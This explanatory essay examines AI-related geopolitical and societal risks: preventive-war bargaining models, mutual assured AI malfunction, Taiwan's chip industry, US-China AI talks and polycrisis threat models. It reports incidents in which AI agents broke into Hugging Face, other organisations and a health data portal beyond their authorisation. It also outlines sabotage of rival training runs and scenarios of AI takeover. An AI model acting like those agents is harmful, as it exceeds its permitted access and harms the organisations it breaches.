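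The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR and OpenAI published detailed accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The week OpenAI took to trace the attack to its own agents is arguably more worrying than the wait for a full report, because the company couldn't disclose its role until it knew about it. Anthropic took longer in another case. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

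It is unclear whether these breaches reduced public trust. To show that they did, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after the news. The polls that Abrams cites found very little trust in AI companies, but they measured it at only one point in time. CNN's September poll asked about data centres instead. Trust may also have been too low already to fall much further.

In 1972, Americans learned that government doctors had spent forty years studying Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that the news led Black men to avoid doctors and reduced their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. Their method assumes the effect was stronger closer to Tuskegee, so other regional differences may explain part of the estimated effect. The betrayal was also far worse than a computer break-in,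 but people who had lost faith in an AI company could similarly ignore its accurate warning about a dangerous flaw.

Some loss of trust would be justified. Someone who reads about the Hugging Face attack and decides not to give an AI agent her bank password is being sensible. Distrust becomes harmful when she also stops believing the independent investigators who reported it.

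## Conflict between states that expect AI to shift power

A government that expects AI to make its rival much stronger may decide to act while it still has the advantage, because no court can force a powerful state to keep its promises. Citizens who distrust an AI company have more options, such as suing it, asking a regulator to step in or no longer using its products. The government may act before the technology exists, and its forecast may turn out to be wrong.

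Political scientists call a war preventive if a state starts it because it expects to be weaker later. Germany's leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight at all. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 from the fighting. A war would then be worth 0.6 on average to the stronger state and 0.2 to the weaker one, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8.

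Governments may fail to reach such a settlement because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each has reason to bluff. Fearon cites the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. If both states in the earlier numerical example believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would insist on at least 0.6, and no settlement could satisfy both.

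The commitment problem can cause war even if both sides agree about who is stronger. A rising state can promise to be moderate in future, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In his interpretation of the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of more oil would have given it leverage over the American economy. A state that led in AI might gain similar leverage by withholding technology that other economies had come to need.

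*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and claims that both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of war then. Powell (2006) helps explain why AI might be unusually dangerous in this respect. He found that the different commitment problems Fearon described all arise from the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts faster than the rising state can compensate its rival.

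### A worked example

A simple version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power would have to be to cause war. Each year, two states divide benefits worth a total of 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, but from next year its chance will be lower by *S*. War costs it *c* per year and permanently settles who gets the benefits. Governments care less about the distant future, so each year's benefits count for only a fraction *d* of the previous year's. The rising state makes the offers, and the declining state accepts or fights.

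If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p* − *c* every year, which is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. If it waits, the rising state will later offer only enough to make war not worthwhile, which is *p* − *S* − *c* a year. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer more today, but it cannot offer more than everything, which is 1. The most that peace can be worth is therefore 1 + *d*(*p* − *S* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). The declining state fights if war is worth more than this, which simplifies to:

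*dS* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*)

This is Fearon's condition, although he uses the rising state's chances of winning and counts the cost of war as a single sum. It holds as long as the declining state would still receive something after the shift. If *c* is greater than *p* − *S*, the rising state can later take everything, so peace is worth at most 1 to the declining state, which is the most the rising state can offer today.

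The table uses *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.9.

| Case | Fall in chance of winning (*S*) | Cost of war per year (*c*) | Value of war | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 3.7 | War |
| Small shift | 0.03 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.13 | Peace |
| Large shift, nuclear war | 0.3 | 3 | −23 | 1 | Peace |

The condition compares 0.27 with 0.04 in the first case and 0.027 with 0.04 in the second. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state lost the same 30 percentage points over ten years, at three points a year, the model would predict peace throughout, because the rising state could make up for each year's loss with a better offer.

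In the third case, nuclear war would do the declining state harm equal to three times the benefits at stake, every year. Much less harm would be enough to prevent war, since peace returns at the larger shift once *c* reaches 0.6. But the terms would be terrible for the declining state, because the rising state could take everything without provoking a war. A real nuclear power would have more leverage, which the model leaves out by letting only the rising state make offers.

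With a yearly cost of 0.1, the model predicts war over any sudden fall of more than about 4.4 percentage points. States have surely expected losses of that size many times without attacking, so either war usually costs far more than this or governments don't calculate this way. The example shows which quantities matter, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how likely a war over AI is.

### Whether leaders would see the shift and believe in it

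A government has a preventive motive only if it believes AI will soon shift power towards its rival. There is little public evidence of what leaders privately believe. American officials often talk about keeping their lead, but they could be saying this to win votes or help an industry. China may not see itself as the declining side. Chris McGuire, a former official on America's National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief encourages China to race, but it also gives it a reason not to attack, because a state that expects to catch up has less to gain from a war now.

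Leaders might go to war even if they thought such a shift was unlikely. If they gave the 30-point shift in the example a 20% chance, their expected loss would be six points, which is still enough for war at the lower cost. They might prefer to wait for clearer evidence, but only if they expected it to arrive before they lost the ability to respond.

Such evidence could be hard to obtain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems. He argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability. Governments would face the same difficulties in assessing each other's AI. A government might miss a real shift in power and never consider war, or it might mistake an impressive demonstration for a decisive weapon.

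Military power also depends on more than the quality of a country's best model. Armed forces have to buy equipment, retrain people and change how they plan operations, much as factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors. If this takes a decade, power will shift by more like three points a year than thirty. Expecting a sudden shift therefore means believing that AI could quickly produce a decisive capability that requires little adaptation, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's communications or a way to find its nuclear submarines.

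### Whether an attack would stop it

In the model, a war settles everything permanently, which is doubtful for AI. Researchers would survive the bombing of a data centre, and their company could keep copies of its software elsewhere. If an attack only delayed the shift, it would be worth much less. In the example, each year of delay would spare the declining state a loss of about 0.3, while a war in which it lost 0.1 a year would mean a total loss of 1. After discounting, the attack would have to delay the shift by about five years to be worthwhile. Sabotage that involved a loss of 0.2 would be worthwhile if it delayed the shift by only one year.

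Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, since governments could often see a rival's programme years before it succeeded. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that governments will use force against a rival's technology when they expect to avoid serious retaliation. If so, an all-out preventive war between the United States and China is much less likely than a limited attack.

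Wars between great powers have often had a preventive motive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that this motive was enough to cause the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, the expectation that AI will shift power raises the risk of war in a crisis, but it can't be used to predict that a war will happen.

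### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If limited attacks are the more likely danger, states might also use the threat of such attacks to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

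Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would learn about the project by spying. They could then secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, use malware to attack the data centre's power supply or cooling. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already close to this situation because large AI projects are easy to find and damage. To make it more stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

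Fearon points out that if the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now. MAIM might solve this problem, because a reliable ability to sabotage the rival's AI at the last moment would serve the same purpose as that commitment. But the declining state has to be sure that the last moment has not already passed. If it fears that the rival will soon hide or protect its data centres, it has a reason to attack early.

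The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines a closely related scenario and concludes that it is stable only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects. They probably can while the best systems need many thousands of advanced chips, but better algorithms could change this. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI system but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and sabotage the project.

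MIRI's team rates the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk that humans lose control of AI as medium. It sees some advantages in slower AI development and little need for governments to cooperate. The team favours an internationally agreed halt to the most advanced AI work, for which it rates the risk of war as low. That comparison overstates the halt's advantage, because rivals who could agree on the rules and inspections it requires would already be less likely to fight.

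Another objection is that MAIM has no clear tripwire. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. MAIM requires it to act against research that improves a little every month, in commercial data centres that also serve hospitals and banks. A government might hesitate until it was too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. The state it attacked would also have to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so a government might easily confuse an accident with sabotage.

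Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has never required certainty. Cold War leaders didn't know exactly what would provoke a nuclear response either, and that doubt made them careful. They also argue that a state facing a rival's superintelligence would have so much at stake that its threats would be believable. Their reply is a fair answer to the demand for a precise tripwire, but it does less to answer the objection about visibility. A government that doesn't know whether its rival is about to win could become reckless.

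MAIM is most plausible as a description of the next few years, while training is still concentrated in large, visible facilities. Governments might do better to use that time to agree on inspections than to rely on sabotage indefinitely.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs for AI, and nearly all of them come from one company, TSMC. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, so the world's most important supply of AI hardware is in one of the places where a war between the United States and China is most likely to start.

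Many people in Taiwan call the industry a "silicon shield", because a war that stopped production would also hurt China. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output. China would probably not gain working factories by invading. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's plants inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. In the bargaining model, all this raises *c*, the cost of war.

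However, the shield protects Taiwan only if destroying the factories would badly hurt China. American export rules have largely stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China still needs Taiwan's other chips, but losing the most advanced chips would now hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they could blockade Taiwan to delay it, and the factories would then be a target.

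Export controls therefore have two opposite effects on the risk of war. By slowing China's progress, they make American leaders less afraid of being overtaken, but they also increase the American lead that Chinese leaders fear. Fearon describes a similar difficulty in Finland's dispute with the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands near Leningrad, and Finland refused partly because it thought he would use them to demand more. Selling advanced chips to China could likewise settle one grievance while making China a stronger opponent in the next dispute. But chips are easier to divide than islands. A government can sell a few at a time, or only older models, so that no single sale changes the balance of power much.

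The United States was doing something like this in 2026. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering few of them (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said this was because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If China succeeds, it will depend less on American designs and Taiwanese factories, which would weaken the silicon shield further.

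China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, so chips are not the main reason for the dispute. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), citing China's official news agency, reports that when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi urged him to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support the island's independence. Hours before the meeting, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks. Expectations about AI could still affect when China acts on its claim.

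### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. They agreed to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China called it the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

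The incident channel could help with the information problem. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, for example, the US government could tell China that it had not ordered an attack. Such an incident is plausible, since VOA reports that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would also be only as fast as the company's investigation, which took a week in the Hugging Face case.

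On 10 November, before travelling to China, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the restrictions would test a fragile détente.

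At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. But none of the written statements from the talks mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, reports that China's account doesn't mention limits on military systems either. It compares the agreement with one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would cover many more operations, but a commander who approved a thousand targets in an hour on a computer's advice might technically satisfy it. TechRadar's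 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue in November, so the discussion in Shenzhen may have taken its place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of this yet addresses the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by limiting its own strength or transferring some of it to its rival. For AI, that could mean capping the largest training runs, with inspections, or guaranteeing the rival a share of the benefits. The two governments have made no such agreement, and Bessent said the military understanding would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. Requiring human approval of major operations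 would not rule out a preventive war either, because humans would be the ones deciding to start it.

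## How separate pressures could combine

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project might also face high unemployment, threats against its officials and voters who no longer believe its warnings. Each problem could make the others harder to handle. A polycrisis is a combination of crises that interact and do more harm than they would separately. The French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze popularized it in 2022.

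### Bales's polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales asks whether AI could cause a catastrophe in this way. He assumes that in the coming decades power stays divided among many governments, companies and other human institutions, so nobody can ignore the united opposition of everyone else. He also assumes that change speeds up but people can still follow it, at least with the help of AI tools. Finally, he assumes that AI agents become common without becoming insatiable, unlike the machine in a well-known thought experiment that conquers the world to make paperclips. Within those limits, he expects AI to improve quickly and spread through the economy, the armed forces and research.

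Bales then makes three claims. First, AI will cause several distinct harms. Second, these harms will interact, and together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, the total damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

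The claim about distinct harms has the most evidence. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, lower wages and the concentration of wealth and power, and cites research on each. He illustrates the scale with WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that cost Britain's health service £92 million. He finished the paper in February 2025 and called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary. That description was out of date by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

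Bales supports the claim about interaction with a general mechanism instead of going through the harms in pairs. He argues that some harms would weaken society's ability to deal with any problem. Inequality could lead to unrest, partly because people who fail to join the elite may try to overthrow it. Repeated attacks and accidents could use up money, staff and public patience. Rich people could protect themselves, for example by using private hospitals, and would have less reason to fix the public ones. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

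Exhausted capacity is the easiest of these to picture. Suppose a city's hospitals have 100 spare beds. A cyberattack that closes a neighbouring hospital would send them 80 patients, and so would a bad flu season. The hospitals could handle either alone, but if both happened in the same week, 60 patients would have no bed. This reasoning works well for a system with a fixed limit but less well for society as a whole, because governments can borrow money, hire people and change the rules in an emergency. Bales makes a good case that interactions could increase harm, but he offers little evidence of how much.

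Bales calls his arguments for the third claim speculative. A few people, companies or countries might gain extreme power and keep it. People might hand over so many decisions that competing AI systems end up shaping society. Or a power-seeking AI might take over more easily because society was already in disarray. Bales adds that concentrated power is easier to seize, and some people think this is why the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than parts of North America.

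Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He compares his approach to NASA's, whose engineers examine how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will. He deliberately leaves aside AI's benefits and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as an accident that leads to careful regulation. That is reasonable in a study of how things could go wrong, but it means readers can't use the paper to judge how likely a polycrisis is.

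### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe begins with one superintelligent system, which quickly reaches almost every part of society and becomes harder to stop with each success. An accumulative one begins with many less powerful AI systems that damage particular parts of society over years. Society eventually becomes so fragile that a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Bales's model mostly describes accumulative risk, and he considers his paper and Kasirzadeh's complementary.

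Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can easily hack household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people are too divided and distrustful to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

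Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the story's blackout across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The Great Depression illustrates her argument better, since democracy survived a similar shock in the United States but not in Germany.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same distinction and classifies mass unemployment, concentrated power and the erosion of knowledge as accumulative risks. Regulators could easily miss such risks because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains, harm can build up through repeated everyday use without any single event that clearly breaks a safety requirement.

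### Barak's "hot mess"

In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, of Harvard and OpenAI, published *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the transition to AGI could go badly. He considers catastrophic misuse, loss of control, rule by a few people and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. He also describes a "hot mess", in which disaster results from many factors rather than a single one. He compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

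Barak thinks the transition will probably go well, but guesses that if it doesn't, a hot mess will be the reason. This guess is less informative than it sounds, because he describes the category as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", which is broad enough to include a large share of bad outcomes almost by definition.

One condition he lists is policy that swings between extremes. A popular backlash might keep AI out of healthcare and self-driving cars while fear of other countries speeds up its use in autonomous weapons. The country would then miss some of AI's greatest benefits while still facing some of its worst risks.

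Barak outlines one way a hot mess could end in war. The table divides his story into seven links and compares each with what had happened by late 2026.

| Link in Barak's story | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many people lose their jobs and the public blames AI | Partly observed | Young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground, but total employment has held up and the cause is disputed |
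| Public opinion turns against AI | Observed | Polls show widespread worry, even without mass job losses |
| Companies build fewer data centres, run short of computing power and favour their most lucrative clients | Plausible | Local opposition has blocked or delayed some projects |
| Terrorists use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release | Plausible | Governments have often imposed emergency restrictions after attacks |
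| Only AI laboratories and security agencies use the best models, and rumours spread when some of these models act in the outside world without permission | Partly observed | AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 |
| China stops releasing open models and begins a secret push for AGI | Plausible | A state that thinks its rival is hiding progress has reason to hide its own |
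| One side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first | Conjectural | Nuclear powers have so far avoided all-out preventive war with one another |

Several of these events have happened without the causes Barak gives for them. Americans turned against AI before it had cost many of them their jobs, and opposition to data centres has mostly had other causes. The AI agents broke out during tests, before any government had withdrawn new models from the public. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in such a sequence needs its own evidence. In Barak's sequence, there is much better evidence for the events than for the connections between them. The last connection is the weakest, because a state with a temporary lead could also use that lead to bargain.

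### Why a detailed story seems likely

A story like Barak's can feel more probable than it is, because each added detail makes the next one easier to imagine. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that U.S.-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, about 0.5% compared with 0.1%, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

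Multiplying the probabilities corrects for this. Suppose each of the first six links in the table has a generous 80% chance of following from the ones before it, and the first strike has a 5% chance of following from all six. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.8^6 × 0.05, or about 1.3%.

But Barak offers the chain only as a rough outline of one possibility, and other chains could lead to a similar disaster. If there were twenty such chains, each with a 1% chance, and no two could both happen, the total risk would be 20%. Nobody has a list of the chains or their probabilities, so we can't infer much about the overall risk of a hot mess from the low probability of this one. That low probability is still a reason not to treat the story as a forecast, even for a reader who finds it convincing.

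### What a common cause does to the odds

Several pressures can occur together even if none of them causes another. Suppose mass displacement, political violence, a collapse of public trust and an international crisis each have a 20% chance of occurring in the next decade. If they are independent, the chance that at least three occur is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or about 2.7%.

Now suppose the pressures share a cause, such as unusually fast progress in AI. Fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each pressure has a 35% chance of occurring if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. Each pressure still has a 20% chance on average. But the chance of three or more occurring is 12.6% if progress is fast and about 0.05% if it is slow, which averages to about 6.3%, more than double the chance if the pressures were independent.

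The chance that none of the four occurs also rises, from 41% to 50%. A common cause therefore makes both a quiet decade and a terrible one more likely. Someone who estimated each pressure separately would miss this, even if the estimates were good. Kokotajlo's button for generating random futures has the same limitation.

The average number of pressures is 0.8 in both cases, so correlation would not change the average harm if the harms simply added up. It would change the average if the harms interacted, as Bales expects. Suppose each pressure does one unit of harm, but the total doubles when three or more occur together. Then the average harm is 0.88 units if the pressures are independent and 1.00 if they have the common cause. The figures are invented, but they show that correlation and interaction are separate claims and that each makes the other more important.

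### Pressures that cancel out

Some pressures could weaken one another. In Barak's story, public anger slows the construction of data centres, which makes computing power scarce. Companies with less computing power could automate fewer jobs, which might calm the anger. Barak traces the effects of the scarcity only as far as greater inequality. If mass job displacement and a strong backlash each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of both would be 4%. If the backlash cut the chance of displacement to 10%, the chance of both would fall to 2%.

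Growth could also help. Barak expects any massive economic effect of AI to come with massive growth, which could pay for a bigger safety net while still reducing the deficit. But a legislature would have to tax the new wealth and spend the revenue in time, and even a rich country could fail to do that if its parties refused to cooperate.

The main weakness of the argument that pressures cancel out is that much of the adjustment depends on governments. Markets make some adjustments on their own, since high prices reduce demand. The blog essay *When the polycrisis hits the omnishambles, what comes next?* describes a capable government as a regulator that dampens shocks. It accuses the American government of doing the opposite, by adding to the chaos and dismantling parts of the administration that could help it understand what is happening. Even if that judgement of the United States is wrong,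 the same shock would probably do more damage where the government is weak or reckless.

### Evidence of interaction in Germany in 1931

Germany's financial crisis of 1931 shows the kind of evidence needed to establish that crises interacted. On 6 June Heinrich Brüning's government, under pressure from nationalists at home, declared that the country had reached the limit of what it could pay in war reparations. Investors withdrew their money, the central bank lost much of its reserves, and on 13 July the Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, failed to open. Thomas Ferguson and Peter Temin used the timing of the withdrawals to argue that political decisions had brought on the currency crisis.

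The banking crisis then affected politics. Sebastian Doerr, Stefan Gissler, José-Luis Peydró and Hans-Joachim Voth compared cities by how much they depended on the Danatbank. In cities that depended on it more, incomes fell further and the Nazi vote rose more. The effect on the vote was stronger in cities with a history of antisemitism. The failure of Dresdner Bank, another large bank, did similar economic damage but raised the Nazi vote less, while Nazi propaganda had concentrated on the Danatbank's Jewish chairman, Jakob Goldschmidt.

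These comparisons are good evidence that the pressures interacted, because similar economic losses had different political effects depending on local prejudice and on whom people blamed. They don't show that the banking crisis alone brought Hitler to power, since the Nazis won 18% of the vote in 1930, before any large bank failed.

A similar test for AI could compare threats against officials in four groups of towns: those with heavy job losses only, a data-centre dispute only, both, or neither. If the increase in threats in towns with both was greater than the two separate increases added together, the pressures would probably be interacting. News reports of job losses and threats in the same month would not show such an interaction.

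### Whether "polycrisis" is only a new name

Critics doubt that the word "polycrisis" adds anything. Cascade Institute's *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* reports that the historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis an "illusion" at the Davos conference. The columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether the word meant more than that many bad things were happening and could affect one another. The institute, which studies polycrises, replies that it can and should mean more. Ferguson also dismissed it as "just history happening", according to Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times*. He is right that interacting crises are nothing new, but their interactions still matter. The word is worth using when it means that crises together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, because that claim could turn out to be false.

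*The mirage of polycrisis* (Cant, 2025) raises a more serious objection, that the concept replaces structural explanation. People may study how crises affect one another and forget to ask what causes them all. For AI, this could lead to the wrong remedy. If job losses, distrust and international tension all come mainly from a race to develop AI, slowing the race would reduce all of them. If they mainly make one another worse, it would help more to strengthen the welfare systems, courts and diplomatic channels that keep one crisis from leading to the next.

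### Recoverable disasters and permanent loss

Pressures that interact can make a disaster much worse without making it permanent. Nazi rule and the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, yet West Germany was a democracy again by 1949. Sienicki and Sienicki define three outcomes that would be permanent for humanity as a whole: extinction, a collapse that destroys the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Anyone who predicts one of these has to explain why the survivors could not recover, even by building institutions quite different from today's.

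Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local crisis can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid did. This explains why a crisis might become global, but not why it would be permanent. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level the next year. The international connections that spread the virus also helped distribute vaccines, although poor countries waited much longer for them.

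Bales better explains how upheaval could become permanent. A ruler with autonomous weapons and constant surveillance might never face a successful revolt, and people who had handed most decisions to AI might lose the skills they needed to take them back. But both scenarios require AI much more capable or more widely used than the systems of 2026. Society could probably recover from most upheaval before AGI. Nuclear war or a severe pandemic might be exceptions, and Bales notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to both.

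Even a recoverable crisis could do permanent harm if it came at the wrong time. A country might need ten years to recover from a depression and a wave of political violence. If its leaders had to decide during those years who would control the first AGI systems, they might decide hastily or leave the choice to whoever was strongest, and the result would be much harder to reverse than the depression.

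## How well political upheaval can be predicted

Governments could prepare for an upheaval more easily if they knew when it would happen, but political forecasters can seldom tell them. They may still be able to estimate how likely an upheaval is over several years, or recognise a weakness that would make one worse. Similarly, geologists can't predict the day of a city's next large earthquake, but they can estimate the chance of one in the next thirty years. An engineer can tell that a school's brick walls would collapse in one without knowing either the date or the chance. A council deciding whether to strengthen the walls needs the engineer's judgement and a rough probability, but not a date.

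### A model of political instability

The best-known statistical model of instability comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues described it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. The episodes include civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people, genocides, and "adverse regime changes", such as a coup against a democracy. Instability began in about 2% of countries in a typical year.

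Because these events are rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine. Doctors who study a rare cancer compare each patient with several similar people who don't have it. For each of 117 outbreaks of instability, Goldstone's team compared the affected country with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that had stayed stable around that time. They used data from two years before each outbreak so that the model would give some warning.

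The model uses only four facts about a country: its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, whether the state discriminates against a minority, and its type of government. Government type is the strongest predictor. The type most at risk is a partial democracy in which rival blocs fight for power and refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of an otherwise similar full dictatorship. Full democracies were not significantly more at risk than full dictatorships.

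Income, inequality, recession and public debt did not significantly improve the model once it included these four facts. Economic shocks may still matter, because a recession could turn ordinary party competition into a fight between uncompromising blocs, and the danger would then appear in the model as an effect of politics. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data on factional politics include some low-level violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues answered by adding separate measures of protest and violence, which hardly changed the results.

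### Why most alarms are false

The model correctly classified about 80% of the cases that became unstable and 82% of those that stayed stable. Most of its alarms would still be false in practice, because instability is rare. Suppose instability begins in 2% of 160 countries each year, or 3.2 countries on average. A model that is right 80% of the time about both groups would catch about 2.6 of them. It would also wrongly flag a fifth of the other 156.8 countries, or about 31, so only about one alarm in 13 would be right. Predicting stability everywhere would be right 98% of the time but would miss every country that became unstable.

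Goldstone and colleagues found nearly the same ratio when they tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only earlier data and flagged the 20% of countries with the highest risk. The table counts each country once per year.

| | Became unstable two years later | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

Instability followed 18 of the 251 alarms, or about one in 14. Even this test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003.

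The model is still useful despite its false alarms. Instability followed 7.2% of the alarms but only 0.3% of the all-clears, so the risk was about 24 times higher in the flagged countries. In the riskiest tenth of countries, the risk was about 11% a year. A country that stayed at that level would have a 44% chance of instability within five years. An aid agency could use these estimates to decide where to store food, though not to predict the next coup.

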